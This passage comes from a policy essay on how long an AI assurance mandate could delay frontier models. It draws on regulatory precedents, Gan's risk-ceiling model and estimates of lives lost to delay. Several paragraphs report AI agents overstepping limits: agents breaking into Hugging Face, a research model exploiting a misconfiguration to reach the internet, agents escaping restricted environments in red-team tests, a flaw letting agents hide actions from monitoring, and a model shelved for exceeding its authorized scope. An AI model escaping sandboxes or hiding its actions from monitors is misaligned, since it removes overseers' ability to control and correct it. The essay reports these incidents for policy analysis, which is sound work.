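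Severnini (2017) studied a much narrower case, the Tennessee Valley Authority's shutdown of two nuclear plants in the 1980s. Coal plants replaced the lost output almost one for one, particle pollution rose nearby, and infants' health may have suffered. This is better evidence that withholding nuclear power does harm, but it does not give a national total. Neither study counts the accidents that stricter rules may have prevented.

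### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India alone had lost about 1.4 million life-years to a decade of delay.

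India had not approved the rice, although studies showed large benefits at low cost. Wesseler and Zilberman infer that the government must have seen some further cost, which nobody can observe directly. In their model, the government can approve the rice now or wait for information that will either confirm that cost or remove it. Waiting made sense only if the perceived cost was at least $199 million a year. They treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power, but the method would produce the same figure if officials had delayed out of honest doubt or because the rice was not ready.

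The main dispute is whether Golden Rice was ready. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, and the 1.4 million figure counts losses from about then. *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, a Scientific American opinion piece on the estimate, said the rice was ready except for regulatory approval. But the first version contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, compared with up to 35 in later ones. *Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) argued that opponents were not mainly to blame, because breeders were still struggling to get good yields in field trials.

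If no usable variety existed until the 2010s, most of the 1.4 million life-years were lost to slow plant breeding rather than to the approval rules. But delays from breeding and regulation are hard to separate. For example, regulators preferred rice without the antibiotic-resistance genes that scientists use as markers, and Wesseler and Zilberman note that removing these genes takes substantial time and effort.

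Later events in the Philippines give clearer evidence of legal delay. The government issued a permit for commercial growing in July 2021, and the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the state rice research institute. Greenpeace Southeast Asia and Masipag, a group of farmers and scientists, had led the petition, the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported. They sought a writ that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. PhilRice appealed, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force (Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025)).

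No experiment can deliver full scientific certainty, so a court that applies that test literally can block a product forever. In the Philippines, one successful petition overturned the approval of Golden Rice, even though the country had approved 225 genetic modifications for food, feed, processing or planting, and its farmers were growing engineered maize on 741,000 hectares.

### The recombinant DNA pause

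In the early 1970s, biologists learned how to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread. In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most. The request had no end date, but the committee called for an international meeting early the next year.

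About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under laboratory precautions matched to its estimated danger, but that a few experiments should stay off limits. The pause had lasted about seven months. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and later relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on riskier experiments in 1976 and lifted it early the next year.

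The pause was short partly because the problem was fairly easy to manage. Laboratories already had ways of containing dangerous microbes, so nobody had to wait for a scientific advance. The people who stopped work also wanted to resume it. The pause delayed only some early experiments, so it is weak evidence of the cost of withholding a finished product.

### What kept delays short

| Case | Time limit | Evidence needed | Length of delay |
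|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1980–92 | None in practice | Trials of safety and effectiveness | Reviews averaged 2.5 years |
| US drugs after 1992 | Ten months for most reviews | Trials of safety and effectiveness | Reviews a third shorter by 1997 |
| US reactors after 1979 | None | Safety rules that changed during construction | 17 months without full-power licences; construction took about twice as long |
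| Golden Rice | None | "Full scientific certainty", for the Philippine court | Expected by 2002; still blocked in the Philippines in December 2025 |
| Recombinant DNA | A meeting planned for early 1975 | Precautions matched to estimated danger | About seven months |

Deadlines shorten the part of a delay that regulators control, but not the time a company needs to produce evidence. Kelsey worked under a deadline and still held thalidomide back because its maker never produced the evidence she asked for. After 1992, FDA had both a deadline and the money to meet it, so the record can't show what a deadline alone would have done.

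Agreeing on tests in advance matters at least as much. Drug companies know roughly what kind of trial the FDA will accept before they start one. But reactor builders faced requirements that changed after they had poured the concrete, and the developers of Golden Rice could not run any test that would have satisfied the Philippine court.

Delays also tended to be shorter where someone with influence wanted approval. Drug companies and AIDS patients pressed the FDA to move faster, and biologists wanted to resume their experiments. The children who might have benefited from Golden Rice had no comparable voice in the court case. Until 1975, a single US agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave the NRC only the regulatory role, because critics thought the old agency had been too willing to approve reactors. An agency charged with promoting a technology can therefore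 shorten delays by lowering the standard for approval.

Lawsuits and local vetoes cause the delays that are hardest to limit in advance. A statute can set a deadline for the regulator, but a court may still suspend the approval at opponents' request, or a county may refuse to cooperate. Removing those powers would also remove a check on a regulator that approves something dangerous.

These cases cannot show how long an approval rule typically delays a product, or how likely a new rule is to cause an open-ended delay. People write about Golden Rice and Shoreham because the delays were extreme, and hardly anyone studies a permit that arrived on time. The cases also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of deadlines, lawsuits or any other factor. Still, Golden Rice shows that an approval process can hold a product back for years with no end date, and the recombinant DNA pause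 shows that a safety pause can be temporary.

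## How long could an assurance mandate hold back an AI model?

None of the jurisdictions discussed so far has a gate for AI models in force, so any estimate of how long one could last has to come from theory. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can promise about both danger and delay. Gan combines a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, with a deadline that limits how many months late any level of capability may arrive. Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on safety productivity (how much a month of safety research lowers the risk from later models), which nobody has measured.

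### Gan's model

The developer in the model has computing power that doubles every six months. Without regulation, it uses 45 percent of this to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

Capability research raises an index, F, from 0, where AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the speed of progress, and better models speed it up further. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of that range in the last three months.

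Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe threatens in a given month, and the model sets it at

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S),

where v is the speed at which capability is rising and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in operation, which accumulates for as long as the model runs. The term k(F) × v is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge shrinks both by the same factor and keeps protecting against later, stronger models. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

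In Gan's example, the hazard at full speed climbs from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A hazard is a rate rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. At 1.2 a month, the chance of catastrophe over one month is about 70 percent.

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, a month of it adds 0.086 to S, which reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent. More compute brings diminishing returns because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Putting all compute into safety research raises the share 20-fold but speeds up learning by a factor of only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.74.

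### The minimum time a ceiling requires

Let c be the ceiling. When the final model arrives, its hazard must be no higher than c. Even if the danger of advancing were zero, the danger of operating the model would remain, so the developer needs

h(1) × e^(−S) ≤ c, which means S ≥ ln(h(1)/c).

Let g be the monthly growth of safety knowledge when all compute goes to safety research and productivity is as Gan assumes. Let a be the true productivity as a fraction of that assumed value. After T months, the developer can have at most a × g × T of safety knowledge. Combining the two conditions gives

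T ≥ ln(h(1)/c) / (a × g).

Pausing, slowing down or doing the research in a different order cannot shorten this time, because the developer still has to produce the knowledge.

In the example, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so the developer has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month and each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

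That figure covers the whole development period, not the delay. Development takes 18 months even at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, the time one forecasting group thinks a rival would need to catch up, so the developer has 30 months in all. For less favourable cases, the minimum is 17.2 divided by the true productivity.

| Safety productivity (assumed value = 1) | Minimum development time | Minimum delay compared with full speed |
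|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | None |
| 0.57 | 30 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 34.4 months | 16.4 months |
| 0.25 | 68.8 months | 50.8 months |
| 0.1 | 172 months | 154 months |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | No limit |

If productivity could be below 57% of the assumed value, no rule would let the regulator guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline. The regulator cannot state any maximum delay if productivity could be close to zero.

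These minimums are too short to be forecasts, because a developer that put all its compute into safety research would have none left to build the model. Gan therefore also looks for a plan that a developer could carry out. In this plan, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research while its compute quadruples. It can then repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent and put the rest into safety, though customers would have no service until the final model was finished. The developer can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any plan would keep both.

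The plan relies on early safety research staying useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the research must be more productive than the plan assumes.

An error in the assumed productivity of safety research would distort the estimated delay much more than an equally large error in the assumed danger of the final model. At the assumed productivity, a final model ten times as dangerous would add only about 10 months to the minimum delay, because the formula takes the logarithm of the danger. Cutting productivity to a tenth would add about 155 months.

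A regulator that learned productivity was low could still loosen the ceiling. At half the assumed productivity, the tightest ceiling that might fit within 30 months is about 0.08 a month, and at a quarter it is about 0.48, roughly ten times the original. The developer could also build a less dangerous final model, which would need less safety knowledge. Technology-forcing rules are meant to encourage this response, but Gan's formula leaves it out by holding the danger of the final model fixed.

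### Fixing the risk or fixing the delay

A ceiling fixes the hazard, so the length of the delay depends on safety productivity. With a pause of fixed length, the developer resumes on a known date, but the remaining risk depends on how much it learned in the meantime. Pollution policy involves a similar choice between a cap, which fixes the quantity of emissions and lets their price vary, and a tax, which fixes the price and lets the quantity vary.

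The table below compares the two kinds of rule. The first three delays come from a simulation in which the developer keeps serving customers and shifts compute from capability research to safety only when it would otherwise exceed the ceiling. They are longer than the minimums in the previous table, which assumed all compute went to safety research throughout. Gan also adjusts the danger of the models at each productivity level so that full-speed development always carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The last column applies Gan's formula to a 12-month pause at the start of development, with compute held constant and safety research at its usual share.

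| Safety productivity (assumed value = 1) | Delay under the risk ceiling | Risk of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 40% |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 57% |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 67% |
| 0 | Permanent | 76% |

The first row shows how Gan calibrated the example, so it isn't a finding. In the rows below it, the delay under the ceiling keeps getting longer, and the risk under the pause keeps getting larger.

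If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can increase the danger, because people are exposed to each hazardous model for longer. In Gan's example, limits on capability research that stretch development from 18 months to 30 would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An early 12-month pause would lower it by 4.7 points if compute kept growing during the pause, because the developer would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous.

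Even a regulator that enforced the ceiling perfectly might not make AI safe. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe over that period would be 77 percent. The simulated plans carry much less risk because the hazard is well below the ceiling for most of the period. The plan that begins with a year of safety research has an 8 percent risk at the lowest productivity at which the plan works.

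### The judgments behind the numbers

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI. It supplied the 18 months of full-speed development, the 75 percent risk, the 12-month deadline and the estimate that a strict safety regime could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan chose the assumed productivity to match that last estimate, so it reflects what the group expects safety research to achieve and is not based on an experiment.

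Other forecasters put the danger much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimates a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk estimate doesn't change the 0.57 threshold, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 a month, less dangerous models would need less time.

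The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code. The derivation of the minimum time is short enough to check by hand and holds for any ceiling the final model would otherwise exceed, but the figures in months in the tables are much less reliable.

Applying the result to a real mandate also requires someone to measure the hazard. Gan assumes assessors can, but a regulator would more likely ask for specified tests or a written safety argument. If the developer can pass those tests with known methods, the delay may be short even when safety productivity is low, though the model may be more dangerous than the regulator thinks. The unlimited delay arises when the law requires a result that nobody knows how to achieve.

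### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A regulator could also limit the pace of development and adjust the limit as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that is risky to develop because society cannot undo it once it exists. People learn about its dangers partly by developing it and partly by waiting, but waiting delays benefits they want sooner. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

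They find that an adaptive speed limit works well even when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or what it wants. In their model, it is also the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later.

The result supports slowing down rather than pausing for a fixed period, but it does not cap the delay. A regulator that keeps the option of stopping may have to use it, and the limit would then be zero for as long as the evidence stayed bad.

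Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. Their paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An adaptive rule would presumably have tightened after the break-in.

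According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* (2026), California Governor Newsom is thinking about calling a special legislative session on AI, but his recommendations list a related measure, a cap on the speed of automated AI research, only as a possible future action.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers have stopped work on frontier models several times this year, usually by choice. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The two-week pause covered training aimed at deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so any delay to that product was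 probably short.

OpenAI paused again later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and the company then fixed the weaknesses they had used.

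OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported a day earlier on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

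Anthropic's voluntary pause was narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause did not stop new products.

The export controls described earlier forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June. The suspension lasted 19 days and was the only one of these interruptions that took a model away from existing customers.

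OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what an assurance mandate would do. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Resuming training on 1 October did not by itself put the model on sale.

There is little sign of commercial damage so far. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, compared with reports of over $40 billion in mid-August. These figures are uncertain and cannot show what OpenAI would have earned without the pauses. They also mostly reflect models already on sale, so the cost of withholding a new model would appear later.

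These pauses are weak evidence of how long a legal gate would last. OpenAI decided for itself when its fixes were good enough, and it restarted training without waiting for outside evaluators to confirm them. Under a gate, someone else would have to accept the evidence. The problems that were fixed quickly were also mostly in computer security, such as software flaws and misconfigured services, which engineers know how to repair. Like the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research, OpenAI did not need a scientific advance to resume. Making a model reliably stay within its instructions, the problem that led to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, may be harder.

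A sample of voluntary pauses will also contain few long ones, because a developer that expected a pause to last two years might never have started it.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Some people fear that society would never lift a ban on advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. He also compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, which shows how much people could lose under a permanent ban. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Refusing the surgery is also dangerous, because people keep dying of disease and old age.

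Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. On these assumptions, a permanent ban would be worse for existing people than an extremely dangerous launch.

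The threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If it extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk of extinction were below 33 percent. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who cares about future generations would give much more weight to extinction and would lose less by waiting.

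The argument shows that a permanent ban might be very harmful, but not that a temporary pause would become permanent. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. But a treaty with no end date would leave the decision to restart to later governments, which might set the standard of proof impossibly high.

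Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI experts about the technology's future, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that this danger is small because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She suggests that people who have this worry trust the present generation to make the decision far more than they trust later generations. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

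Her reply makes a persuasive case that a ban would not last forever. Demand for AI is large, and many companies and governments would have a strong interest in restarting, as biologists did during the recombinant DNA pause. Golden Rice is a less encouraging precedent, but AI developers have far more political influence than the children who stood to gain from it.

A temporary ban could also do much of the damage that Bostrom describes. A restart after 40 years would come too late for most people who are now middle-aged. Grace says the risk of an extremely long stop is low, but her post is a brief set of what she calls very quickly written points, and it gives no figures for how long past bans have lasted. Neither her argument nor Bostrom's includes a probability that a legislator could use.

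### Expiry dates, review deadlines and conditional approval

Legislators could write limits on delay into the mandate. The simplest is an expiry date, after which the requirement lapses unless the legislature renews it. Defenders of the requirement would then need a majority to keep it, rather than supporters of AI development needing a majority to remove it.

In Gan's terms, an expiry date turns a rule that fixes the risk into one that fixes the delay. If safety research proves unproductive, the developer may release the model on the expiry date even though its hazard is still above the ceiling. A legislature could soften this by giving the regulator the power to stop a release once the gate lapses, which would shift the burden of proof to the government. Ignorance alone could then no longer delay a model indefinitely, but officials could still block one if they had good evidence against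 it.

An expiry date also cannot bind a later legislature. Congress rewrote its own deadlines for car makers, and it could just as easily extend an AI assurance mandate. An expiry date limits the delay under the existing law, but renewal could make the total delay much longer.

A review deadline guarantees an end to the review only if the law lets the developer proceed when the regulator misses the deadline, as the American AI Security Act would. The law also has to say whether the clock restarts when the regulator finds an application incomplete. The FDA restarted the clock this way when it reviewed thalidomide. Otherwise, it would have had to reject the application or let the drug through.

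If the agency has too few staff, developers could submit more evidence than reviewers can read in 60 days, and automatic approval would let models go on sale without a proper assessment. A mandate could reduce this risk by funding reviewers through fees, as the 1992 drug law did, and by specifying the tests in advance. None of this limits the time a developer needs to produce acceptable evidence, which is the delay that Gan's formula describes.

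Conditional approval would let a developer release a model under restrictions before the evidence is complete, much as the interim standards kept cars on sale. The regulator might limit access to selected hospitals or laboratories, require monitoring, or make the developer disable the most dangerous functions. A restricted release could deliver some of the most valuable benefits early while limiting how many people could misuse the model.

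Restricting customer access does less to control a model that is dangerous inside the company. The system that gained internet access in September was a research model, and no condition on public release would have prevented the incident. A gate on training would address that danger directly, but conditional approval would be harder to use there because there is no finished product to release to a few trusted users. The developer could train a smaller model or work under tighter security in the meantime. If the regulator still found the evidence inadequate, people would get no benefit from the larger model until the regulator changed its mind or the gate expired.

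## How many lives would a delay cost?

About 170,000 people die around the world every day. Some people who want AI to advance quickly count all of those deaths as the result of a day's delay. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos makes the strongest version of this claim. In a line that Merion West quotes, he writes that AI will make people immortal, so "every month we delay its progress costs 5 million lives", which is about 167,000 a day.

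Bostrom uses the figure more cautiously. He counts the 170,000 daily deaths as part of what people face without superintelligence, and weighs them against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. In his model, a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, but about 0.07 percent of people would still die each year. With 8.2 billion people, that is roughly 16,000 deaths a day, about 90 percent fewer than today.

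Anyone who estimates that delay would lead to 170,000 deaths a day is assuming that AI would eventually prevent almost every death, and that delaying an AI system by a day delays the cures by a full day. Bostrom's model comes close to making both assumptions, because in it mortality falls as soon as the AI is launched.

### Deaths, share and pass-through

A more useful estimate multiplies three numbers:

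lives lost per day of delay = daily deaths × share AI would eventually prevent × pass-through.

The share covers only deaths that the delayed model and its successors would prevent and that medicine would not prevent without them. Pass-through is the fraction of a day by which a benefit is delayed when the frontier model is delayed by one day. It is 1 if cures are delayed by as long as the model, and 0 if patients would receive them on the same date anyway.

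Suppose, using numbers invented to show the arithmetic, that AI would eventually prevent 10 percent of deaths and the pass-through is 0.25. Each day of delay would then lead to 170,000 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 4,250 deaths, and a year's delay would lead to about 1.6 million. The result is one-fortieth of the headline claim, but a year's delay would still lead to more deaths than occur on the world's roads in a year.

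The next table shows the lives lost to a one-year delay under other assumptions.

| Share AI would eventually prevent | Pass-through 0.05 | Pass-through 0.25 | Pass-through 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,000 | 155,000 | 620,000 |
| 10% | 310,000 | 1.6 million | 6.2 million |
| 50% | 1.6 million | 7.8 million | 31 million |
| 100% | 3.1 million | 15.5 million | 62 million |

The largest figure in the table is 2,000 times the smallest, and nearly all of that difference comes from disagreement about the share and the pass-through. The death count adds almost nothing to the range, since even in 2021, a pandemic year with about 69 million deaths, the daily number was only about 12 percent above 170,000.

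The formula works whether the cures arrive all at once or spread slowly. Let N be the number of daily deaths and s(t) the share that AI prevents t days after the model's release, rising gradually to a final value s. A delay of D days with a pass-through of p moves that whole curve pD days later. The lives lost are N times the area between the old curve and the new one:

N × ∫ [s(t) − s(t − pD)] dt = N × s × p × D.

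The gap between the curves is pD days wide at every height, so a slow rise and a sudden jump to the same final share give the same total. This assumes that daily deaths stay constant and that the delay doesn't change the shape of the curve.

The deaths caused by a delay often happen long after the delay itself. If a cure would reach patients ten years after the model's release, delaying the release by a week makes the cure a week late. The delay causes the deaths of people who die of the disease during that extra week, about a decade from now. Someone who dies this week would die with or without the delay.

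Counting lives also leaves out how much time each person loses. Someone who survives cancer at 85 may die of heart disease at 88, while a child who survives malaria may live another seventy years. If AI slowed ageing itself, even an 85-year-old could lose many years to a delay.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument for a large share is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, predicts that AI could compress the medical progress of the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. That period would begin once "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. It would design and direct experiments as well as analyse the results.

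He estimates that about once a year somebody invents a tool as important as genome sequencing or gene editing, and that these inventions arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that a much larger supply of talented researchers could produce such inventions at ten times the present rate. The same few scientists tend to produce them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of them also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

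Amodei adds that scientists often make these discoveries years later than they could have. His example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. This example is weaker than it looks, because even a brilliant researcher in 1990 would have lacked the data that biologists later used to work out what CRISPR was for. They did so only in the mid-2000s, once they had sequenced enough bacteria and viruses to compare their DNA.

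Within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150. He says his list of predictions is "not based on any rigorous methodology". He does not expect progress to speed up a hundredfold, because cells take time to grow, experiments on animals can take months, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.

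Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so preventing 95 percent of those deaths, as Amodei predicts, would lower total deaths by about 15 percent until the survivors began dying of other causes. The 10 percent in the illustration is therefore modest compared with what he expects. If his cancer prediction came true and the pass-through were 1, a year's delay would lead to about 9.5 million more deaths from cancer alone.

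Ordinary medicine would prevent some of those deaths even if AI were delayed. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year for decades. Ten more years at that pace would lower them by about 18 percent.

A shortage of human data may also limit how much AI can speed up drug development. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), points out that most AI systems for drug discovery learn mainly from animals and from cells in dishes, which are imperfect models of the human body. Better predictions would require much more data from people, which researchers get by running trials. A more capable model could make better use of the existing data, but it could not replace the missing human data.

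A cure also has to reach the people who need it. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics cure most cases. Amodei argues that medicines have a better record of reaching users than many other technologies, but he accepts that poverty and inequality affect whether infectious diseases can be eradicated everywhere. AI could therefore prevent a much smaller share of deaths than it makes preventable.

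### Clinical trials

Estimates usually put drug development at 10 to 15 years. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a candidate drug typically spends 7 to 8 of those years in the American or European regulatory pipeline. Human trials take up much of that time. The table gives the FDA's figures for each phase, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Phase | Participants | Duration | Drugs that move on |
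|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3: proof of benefit | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplied, these rates imply that 6 or 7 percent of drugs get through all three phases. Teslo puts the success rate for drugs that enter trials at about 10 percent. Her average for Phase 3 alone is 57.8 percent, about twice the FDA's figure, so single-phase rates depend heavily on who is counting and how.

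A few months' delay to an AI model matters even when trials take seven years. If a drug enters trials as soon as a model has designed it, a month's delay to the model delays the drug by a month, whether the trials last one year or seven. Long trials put off the date of the cure, but they don't lower the pass-through from model delay to drug delay.

Trials lower the pass-through only when drugs have to queue for them. Suppose hospitals can start 100 trials a month and 600 drugs are already waiting. If new drugs from a better model were only as promising as those, they would join the back of the queue and wait six months, so a three-month delay to the model would cause no extra deaths. But if the new drugs were twice as likely to work, they would go to the front. Hospitals would then give 100 places to worse drugs in each month without the model, and the pass-through would be close to 1 again.

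Amodei expects such a queue, and warns that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" a system designed for a slower flow of drugs. If he is right, and good drugs are already waiting, a delay to the model would cause fewer deaths than his medical forecast alone suggests. Reforming the approval process would bring cures forward, but it would also raise the pass-through, because fewer drugs would be held up by something other than the model.

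Amodei and Teslo disagree about whether better drugs would shorten trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. They can test a drug with a large effect on fewer patients. Regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, and Amodei thinks roughly a year from start to finish could become normal for drugs that work very well.

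Unlike most trials, the COVID vaccine trials took place while thousands of people were catching the disease every day, so researchers soon knew whether vaccinated volunteers were falling ill less often. A trial of a drug against ageing might have to follow people for decades.

Teslo uses osteoporosis to show that making a trial more likely to succeed need not make it faster. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for this bone disease, and 83.7 percent of its Phase 3 trials succeed. But fractures are fairly rare, so a trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. A drug that prevented far more fractures might need a smaller trial, as Amodei would expect, but rare or slow side effects would still take time to appear.

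Slow trials affect the number of lives lost more by discouraging investment than by delaying cures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which each year cut from the time to market raised investment by an estimated 7 to 23 percent. If companies avoid diseases that need long trials, some cures that AI makes possible will never reach patients. That lowers the share of deaths AI would prevent, with or without a mandate.

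### What AI has done for patients so far

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the agency should decide on in early 2027. Psoriasis rarely kills, so an approval would set an important precedent but provide little evidence about lives saved.

The label "AI-discovered" is also disputed, because there is no agreed rule for how much of the work AI must do. The company Nimbus, for example, discovered zasocitinib by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations.

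Results from earlier trials are encouraging but limited. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with the FDA's usual figure of 70 percent. In Phase 2, where a drug first has to show signs of working, 4 of 10 succeeded. With only ten drugs, that result is indistinguishable from the usual 33 percent. So far, AI may have been better at designing safe molecules than effective ones.

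AI for screening and diagnosis has better evidence, because a hospital can test software much faster than a company can test a drug. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists in that group did 44 percent less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

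A trial in Taiwan did measure deaths. Software read the electrocardiograms of about 16,000 hospital patients and, for half of them, warned doctors when the risk of dying looked high. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. That is about one life saved for every 140 patients in the warning group, but the margin of error was wide enough to include almost no benefit.

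There is less evidence of this kind for general-purpose models. In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model already on sale, across nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Their patients were slightly more likely to report feeling better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

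A frontier mandate would have delayed none of these benefits. The Swedish and Taiwanese systems are specialised tools that take far less computation to train than the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing also applies only above a computing threshold. The Kenyan assistant used an existing model, which a rule on new releases would have left on sale. Researchers designed the drugs now in late trials years before the current frontier models existed.

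In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that medical research can continue without superintelligence and that narrow AI can speed it up. The record so far supports them on narrow AI. But we can't tell from it how much more a general system would do, because no hospital or drug company has yet had the "virtual biologist" that Amodei describes. If Amodei is right about what such a system could do, narrow AI would provide only a small part of the benefits that a delay postponed.

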